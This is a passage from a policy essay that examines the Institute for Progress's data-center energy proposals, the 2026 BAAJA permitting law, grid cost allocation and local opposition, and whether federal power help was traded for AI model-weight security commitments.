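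BAAJA sets tighter deadlines for reviews and permit decisions. It also cuts the time to sue over energy projects to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026); the general limit for suits against the federal government is six years. The version that senators introduced created categorical exclusions for putting new wires on existing power lines and upgrading existing gas pipelines, both of which the R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026) supports. The law also gives federal regulators more authority over interstate power lines and reduces states' power to delay some of those lines or to challenge projects over water quality.

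Transmission may benefit most. A line through several states can fail because each state wants the others to pay for it. Josh Harder, a Democratic congressman from California, told Utility Dive that the bill's cost-sharing rules were probably its most important part (DiGangi, 2026, *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks*). The 150-day limit would help with disputes like the one over Cardinal-Hickory Creek only by making opponents sue sooner, and their cases could still take years.

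How much the law speeds up permitting will also depend on agency staffing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress needs to give agencies enough money to rebuild their capacity to process permits. The White House, which supports the law, expects $1.5 trillion in new energy investment, but it made that prediction before anyone had used the law.

### Who pays for the grid

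When a utility builds new lines for a data center, it can spread part of the cost over all of its customers. Consumer advocates from five states complained about this in July 2026, objecting that federal regulators had ordered changes in the PJM region without settling who would pay for grid upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

BAAJA requires utilities to charge data centers more for transmission and use the money to lower other customers' charges. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, estimate that data centers could pay $55 billion, $35 billion more than under current policy. They analyzed the bill before the Senate passed it, so the final figure may differ. States can add protections under the bill's "Ratepayer Protection Floor."

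These charges are unlikely to deter many AI companies, because electricity is a small part of their costs. The benefit to households is less certain, because transmission is only one part of an electricity bill and data centers can also raise prices by competing for limited power.

### Opposition to the law and to data centers

Environmental groups attacked BAAJA mainly as a gift to AI companies. In the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026), a coalition warned of more gas-powered sites that would pollute the air, use up local water and raise electricity bills. Liu and colleagues report a BloombergNEF estimate that building all the gas plants planned for data center sites would raise emissions from US power generation about 10% above their 2025 level.

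Supporters reply that the old rules also delay clean energy. Whitehouse backed the bill to get more renewable projects built. After Democrats won the midterm elections, some critics wanted to wait for a better deal in the next Congress. Heinrich and Whitehouse refused. *On Anti-BAAJA Bullshit* (Trembath, 2026) quotes Whitehouse saying that there was no guarantee of another compromise that could pass the Senate. Whether the bill leads to more renewable projects depends partly on the administration, which has shown little interest in approving wind and solar farms.

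Some supporters said the bill would not help data centers at all. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejects both that claim and the claim that the bill was an unqualified gift to the industry. Heatmap's polling found that 71% of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier.

BAAJA leaves those opponents with most of their power. It offers local officials technical help in assessing projects but leaves them in control of zoning. In the first half of 2026, local opposition helped to block or delay at least 106 data centers, worth about $198 billion in planned investment, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by Liu and colleagues. In November, voters passed more than 40 local measures against data centers, including at least 17 outright bans. New Democratic governors in at least nine states had campaigned on pausing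 or restricting construction. Fist and Datta discuss local resistance mostly as an obstacle to power lines, but by late 2026 it had become an obstacle to the data centers themselves. Faster federal permits could increase that resistance if residents feel that the federal government is ignoring them.

### Did IFP influence any of this?

IFP campaigned for permitting reform. In February 2026 it backed the FREEDOM Act, a bill meant to stop presidents from canceling projects that already had permits. In October it published *How the Permitting Deal Works* (Institute for Progress, 2026) to explain BAAJA, and days before the House vote its co-founder made a last appeal in *It's now or never for permitting reform in Congress* (Stapp, 2026). These efforts are good evidence of what IFP wanted, but they don't show that it changed the bill or anyone's vote.

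The timing also doesn't show whether the institute's papers influenced policy. Biden's order came three months after Fist and Datta's October paper and also promoted building AI data centers in the United States, but White House staff could have reached the same idea on their own. Trump supported gas and faster permits before the playbook came out. Senators had already negotiated a bipartisan permitting bill in 2024.

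A better test of IFP's influence is whether the government adopted ideas distinctive to the series. Federal land, categorical exclusions and support for gas had many other advocates. The 5 GW zones and DPA loans that bypass NEPA are much more specific to Fist and Datta, and neither appears in Trump's July 2025 order or among BAAJA's main provisions. IFP may have had more influence in private briefings, but the public record mostly shows that it agreed with the direction policy was already taking.

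## Power in exchange for security: is energy policy AI governance?

The fifth premise, that government help should depend on security, is the part of the series closest to AI governance. This condition would give the federal government a say in how companies protect their most powerful models.

### Why companies underprotect their models

A thief who broke into an AI company would mainly want its model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model responds. Producing them takes enormous amounts of hardware and electricity, but anyone who steals a copy can run the model fairly cheaply. The Institute for Progress listed several early attacks in its October 2024 paper. In 2023 a hacker stole information about the design of OpenAI's technology from its internal messaging system. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for two Chinese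 firms. That October, OpenAI reported that a Chinese group had sent its employees phishing emails. These cases show that spies are interested in AI companies, although none was a known theft of a leading model's weights.

IFP's February 2025 playbook calls the weak protection of AI models a market failure. If China stole a model and used it for military purposes, the developer would lose some business, but the American public would bear most of the harm. The developer therefore has too little reason to prevent the theft. Competition makes this worse, because a company that spends time and money stopping state-backed hackers may fall behind rivals that do not. Companies also lack the expertise to stop such hackers on their own.

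The government's offer of faster power is supposed to change that calculation. Suppose strong security costs a company *c*, falling behind less careful rivals costs it another *L*, and getting power sooner is worth *b*. The company gains from the exchange if:

b > c + L

*L* shrinks as more rivals accept the same terms, so the first companies would be the hardest to persuade. The government could also remove *L* by requiring strong security of every developer by law. Fist and Datta prefer to offset it by offering the companies something they want.

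### Security levels and standards

The series takes its security levels (SLs) from a May 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organization. SL1 is enough to stop an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000. SL4 should stop routine operations by the world's most capable spy agencies, and SL5 might stop a top-priority operation by one of those agencies with a budget of up to $1 billion.

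Fist and Datta chose SL4 for the next generation of clusters because they thought it ambitious but probably attainable, and wanted companies to plan for stronger protection later. Even SL4 would need new technology. Amazon has built an isolated cloud that handles top-secret data for the CIA, but the Institute for Progress doubts that its design allows training across many thousands of chips. The playbook's security section calls for protection against "the most sophisticated attackers" but names no level, so it could mean SL4 or SL5.

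The playbook would have companies meet existing government standards, including:

- **Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, Level 3**, which the Defense Department uses for contractors whose sensitive information might attract state-backed hackers.
- **The "Optimal" level of the federal zero trust model**, which limits each user or program to the data it needs for a task and monitors access automatically.
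- **FedRAMP High**, a baseline for cloud services that hold highly sensitive unclassified data.
- **Standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)** for writing secure software, developing AI models, protecting sensitive information and designing secure hardware.

Fist and Datta admit that these standards would not be enough against the best attackers. Several of the standards were written to protect unclassified government information, not a building with a million AI chips.

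The playbook therefore asks the government for direct help. Intelligence agencies would give companies a contact who could warn them about weaknesses, and would stage attacks on the data centers to find more. They would also screen employees, watch for insiders working for a foreign power, and track chip shipments. The Energy and Defense Departments would help with building design, and federal research agencies would work on chips that resist physical tampering.

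Fist and Datta say less about enforcement. They point to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories. It lets the Commerce Department demand security reports and take back money from companies that break their commitments. The same approach could work for a loan or a lease. It would be harder to apply to a permit, because the government cannot take back the year a company has already saved through faster permitting.

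### Whether the exchange took place

Biden's January 2025 order came closest to the exchange. The text in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) told the Defense and Energy Departments to put several security terms in their leases with AI companies:

- The company had to follow cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards, which NIST would select, for property including model weights.
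- It had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a NIST body, to allow research and testing of its models for national security and other significant risks.
- It had to report its investors, and limit the role of anyone whom the departments considered a security risk.
- It had to offer its models to the government for national security work, on terms at least as good as market rates.

IFP judged Biden's requirements too weak to keep American technology from foreign spies. But the requirements went further than the playbook in one respect, because they included tests of the models themselves. Protecting a model from theft doesn't stop it from behaving dangerously or its owner from misusing it. Readers who worry mainly about dangerous behavior would probably have preferred Biden's requirements.

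Those terms had little time to take effect. Trump revoked the order in July 2025, and the Energy Department did not ask for proposals to build at Oak Ridge, Savannah River and Idaho National Laboratory until that September, as Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) reported.

Trump's replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), has no comparable terms. Under the order, financial support should be "consistent with the protection of national security" and leases on military bases are "subject to security and force protection considerations". It does not mention model weights or testing. Agencies can still add security terms to a lease, but the order does not require them to.

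The most advanced example on federal land is at Savannah River in South Carolina. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), the part of the Energy Department that manages nuclear weapons, chose the company Amentum to negotiate a lease there. Amentum would build a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of on-site power, first from gas and later from nuclear reactors. The announcement says that any deal must pass "safety and security evaluations", but doesn't describe any protection for AI models. The lease was still to be negotiated, so the two sides could still agree on some. The data center would be a fifth of the minimum size of a Special Compute Zone.

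BAAJA does not offer power in exchange for security either. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the bill as introduced, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), lists seven titles, none of which deals with AI security. In press accounts of the later versions, such as Blum's *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (2026), the conditions on data centers concern who pays for power.

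Even those conditions may weaken. On December 3, the Senate approved a follow-up bill that would exempt data centers used mainly for internet access or communications from some grid charges. The environmental law group Earthjustice thinks the exemption might cover cloud companies and services like ChatGPT, according to *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026), a post on a climate blog that opposes the change. The House has not yet voted on the bill.

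BAAJA would require utilities to list their electricity sales to data centers separately, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). Those figures could incidentally help with oversight by letting officials notice large new clusters, but they would leave out power that a company generates for itself.

### Bargaining with a company that has its own gas plant

The exchange works only if companies need the government's help. A company that runs its own gas plant on private land, as many now do, needs no federal lease or loan, so the government has no contract to which it could attach security terms.

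In the inequality above, *b* is the value of the time that a company saves compared with its best alternative. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay at a 100 MW site costs $550 million. If that cost rises in proportion to size, a year is worth about $27.5 billion to a 5 GW cluster, and a company might accept very expensive security to save that much. The offer is worth about $7 billion if federal help saves only three months compared with building a private gas plant, and nothing if it saves no time.

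Trump's order further reduced the government's bargaining power. It directed the Environmental Protection Agency to help speed up permits under the Clean Air Act and other laws, on private as well as federal land, with no security commitments in return. A company has little reason to make such commitments to get help that is available without them.

The turbine shortage might give the government more to bargain with, because private gas plants need turbines too. The government could reserve DPA priority orders for companies with strong security, which would extend the exchange to private land as long as it did not give priority to everyone. Fist and Datta propose priority orders, but discuss security conditions mainly for DPA loans.

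The government also has powers unrelated to electricity. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes a 2026 order requiring Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Within hours, the company disabled them for every customer. If officials can do that, they can probably find ways to demand better security without offering a power plant. An offer may still work better for SL4, which requires years of cooperation between companies and intelligence agencies.

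### Safer AI or just faster AI?

People who worry about AI risk can reasonably disagree about whether to support the series. Supporters can cite two of its own reasons for building at home, oversight and security, of which security is the stronger. The order to Anthropic applied to an American company's models, and American law can often reach such a company wherever it keeps its chips. Domestic clusters matter more for physical inspection and for keeping a foreign government from seizing the hardware or demanding access to it.

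Supporters can also argue that working on energy helps safety researchers get heard in Washington. In April 2025, Fist testified to a House science subcommittee at a hearing about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In the written testimony, Fist (2025) asked for faster environmental permits and help with the risks of new energy technology. Fist also asked for a large federal program on interpretability (the study of how AI models reach their outputs), trial versions of highly secure data centers, and new Energy Department rules to protect models from hostile states. One person can therefore present both agendas to the same lawmakers, but the hearing was about Chinese AI, so the testimony does not show that the energy proposals made the lawmakers more receptive to the rest.

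The main objection is that more power means faster AI. Its strength depends on what would happen without the new permits. If a cluster would otherwise open in Abu Dhabi on the same date, faster American permits change only its location. If it would otherwise open in Ohio a year later, they bring a more powerful model a year sooner and leave safety researchers a year less to work. The safety case for the series therefore depends heavily on the second premise, that a power shortage will send clusters abroad. So far the largest clusters have stayed in the United States, which strengthens the objection. But companies have found ways to get power without much federal help, so faster permits may not have changed the pace of AI much.

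In August 2025, Fist, Burga and Hwang replied to some worries of this kind, though not specifically to criticism of the series, in the IFP essay *Preparing for Launch*. They argue that many proposals for reducing AI risk ignore the harm caused by delay. For example, they cite an estimate that a set of achievable medical technologies, including new vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, could save 3.6 million lives a year. They also agree with critics who say that safety proposals such as licensing large models rely on "brittle, top-down control". They propose instead to speed up defensive technologies, so that tools for finding software flaws or detecting new diseases arrive before AI makes attacks easier.

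This is a better argument for choosing which technologies to speed up than for building more data centers. The essay itself says markets will not deliver the most important benefits first. Extra electricity can be used to train a model that finds new vaccines or one that helps make a biological weapon, and the playbook's security terms do not distinguish between them. A Special Compute Zone that followed the essay's reasoning might also reserve some of its chips for defensive research.

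Another objection is that easier permitting could pass without the security conditions, as had largely happened by December 2026. Trump's order and BAAJA both made building easier without requiring companies to protect their models, although IFP had called security essential. IFP supported BAAJA anyway. That makes sense for an organization that also wants cheaper energy and more housing, but a researcher who cares only about AI risk might have supported it only with security terms.

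The series also relies on rivalry with China, which can discourage restraint. Fist and Datta warn that the Bank of China has committed $140 billion to AI data centers and other AI projects, and they treat competition between countries as a reason to build faster. Yet they blame competition between companies for weak security, and the same reasoning could apply to countries, since a government that fears falling behind has less reason to slow down for safety. IFP responds that no other strong democracy could take America's place if it lost its lead.

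How much security helps in that rivalry depends on the size of the lead. In the April 2025 testimony, Fist estimated that DeepSeek's models were about eight months behind the best American ones. With a lead that short, keeping a model secret delays rivals by only months. Those months could still be valuable if defenders use them to fix vulnerable software, which Fist also recommended. Anyone who stole a leading model could catch up at once.

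In 2026, AI company staff and leaders publicly called for measures to pace AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in a June essay that AI was advancing exponentially while policy moved at its usual speed, according to Noema. Someone who wants to slow AI down could still want the clusters in America, because Washington can more easily pace construction and training on its own territory. But it would be odd to reward companies for good behavior with the fastest possible growth while also trying to limit how fast they grow.

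The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Fist and Datta would instead reward companies for accepting safeguards. The ban would solve the problem of the private gas plant, because it would also cover companies that want nothing from the government. But it could push clusters abroad, where American safeguards would be harder to enforce.

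### Careers between energy and AI policy

Fist spent four years as a machine learning engineer and led a strategy team at an AI hardware company before moving into policy, according to *Tim Fist*, a profile by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Datta came from energy and infrastructure finance. The playbook draws on two papers Datta wrote in 2023, one about bringing new geothermal technology to market and another, with Skanda Amarnath, about how public policy sped up the shale boom.

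Their partnership suggests that the work requires people who can estimate how many chips a future model will need and convert that into megawatts, who understand why a bank would refuse to lend to a new kind of reactor, and who know what an agency can do without a new law. One person rarely has all these skills, so a researcher might do better to master one and learn enough of the others to work with a partner.

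"Compute in America" also shows the need for a fourth skill, computer security. It names specific laws and loan programs in its energy proposals, but its security proposals are mostly a list of standards that it describes as incomplete. IFP later commissioned more detailed work, including an essay by Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, on how to reach SL5.

Besides writing long reports, Fist and colleagues answered in March 2025 a White House request for ideas on its AI action plan. Fist reused many of those recommendations in the testimony to Congress a few weeks later. Such requests have short deadlines, which favors people who have already done the research. The playbook went further and listed what a new executive order should contain.

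The Carnegie Endowment and Epoch AI do related work on where companies build data centers and how much power the data centers use. Duke's Nicholas Institute studies the grid, and the Federation of American Scientists works on the agencies that issue permits. Fist told Congress that officials lacked the technical staff to judge foreign AI models for themselves, and suggested a new team at NIST, which can hire more flexibly and pay relatively well. These examples don't show how many jobs are open, or how often advice on AI governance careers recommends working on energy.

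People concerned mainly with AI risk may be most useful working on the security terms rather than the permits. Power companies, construction unions and the AI industry already lobby for faster building, but they have less reason to ask for stricter conditions. A researcher could draft a template lease specifying which standards apply, who inspects the site, and what the company loses if it doesn't meet them. The Energy Department could use one at Savannah River, where it had not yet negotiated the terms as of July 2026.
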